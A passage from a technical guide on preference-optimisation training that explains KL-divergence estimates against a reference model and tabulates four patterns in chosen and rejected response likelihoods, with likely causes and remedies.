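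Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, and training changes these to 99.9% and 0.1%. KL(π_ref ‖ π) is then 2.76 and KL(π ‖ π_ref) is 0.69. The first is more sensitive to answers that the model has stopped giving, and the second to new answers that the reference model would rarely give. For either estimate, the samples must follow the model's actual probabilities, so the developer can't lower the sampling temperature or exclude unlikely tokens.

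Both estimates are noisy for long responses. A steadier method is to compute the divergence between the two models' full next-token distributions at each position of a sampled response and add up the results. Dividing the total by the number of tokens makes responses of different lengths easier to compare.

### Four patterns and what to do about them

The remedy should depend on the model's sampled answers as well as the likelihoods. A fall in the likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected responses can be deliberate. TRL's `apo_down` loss lowers both, for cases where the model's own answers are already better than the chosen ones.

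| Pattern on held-out pairs | Likely cause | Next check | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen up, rejected down | Training is working as intended, or the model is learning a difference in style | Sampled answers and, with images, the image's contribution to the gap | None if the answers have improved. Otherwise, pairs with fewer differences in style |
| Both down | The two responses' gradients overlap, or the rejected responses are long or very unlikely | Sampled answers, the fixed alternatives and the CHES score | None if the answers are still good. Otherwise, an earlier checkpoint, then an added SFT term |
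| Both up | The push towards the chosen response is too strong, often because of an SFT term | Whether the faults of the rejected responses appear more often in samples | A smaller weight on the SFT term |
| Gap wider without use of the image | Wording or familiar facts are enough to identify the chosen response | The gap with a similar image for which the rejected response is correct | Pairs that differ only in a visual detail, with a second image that reverses the preference |
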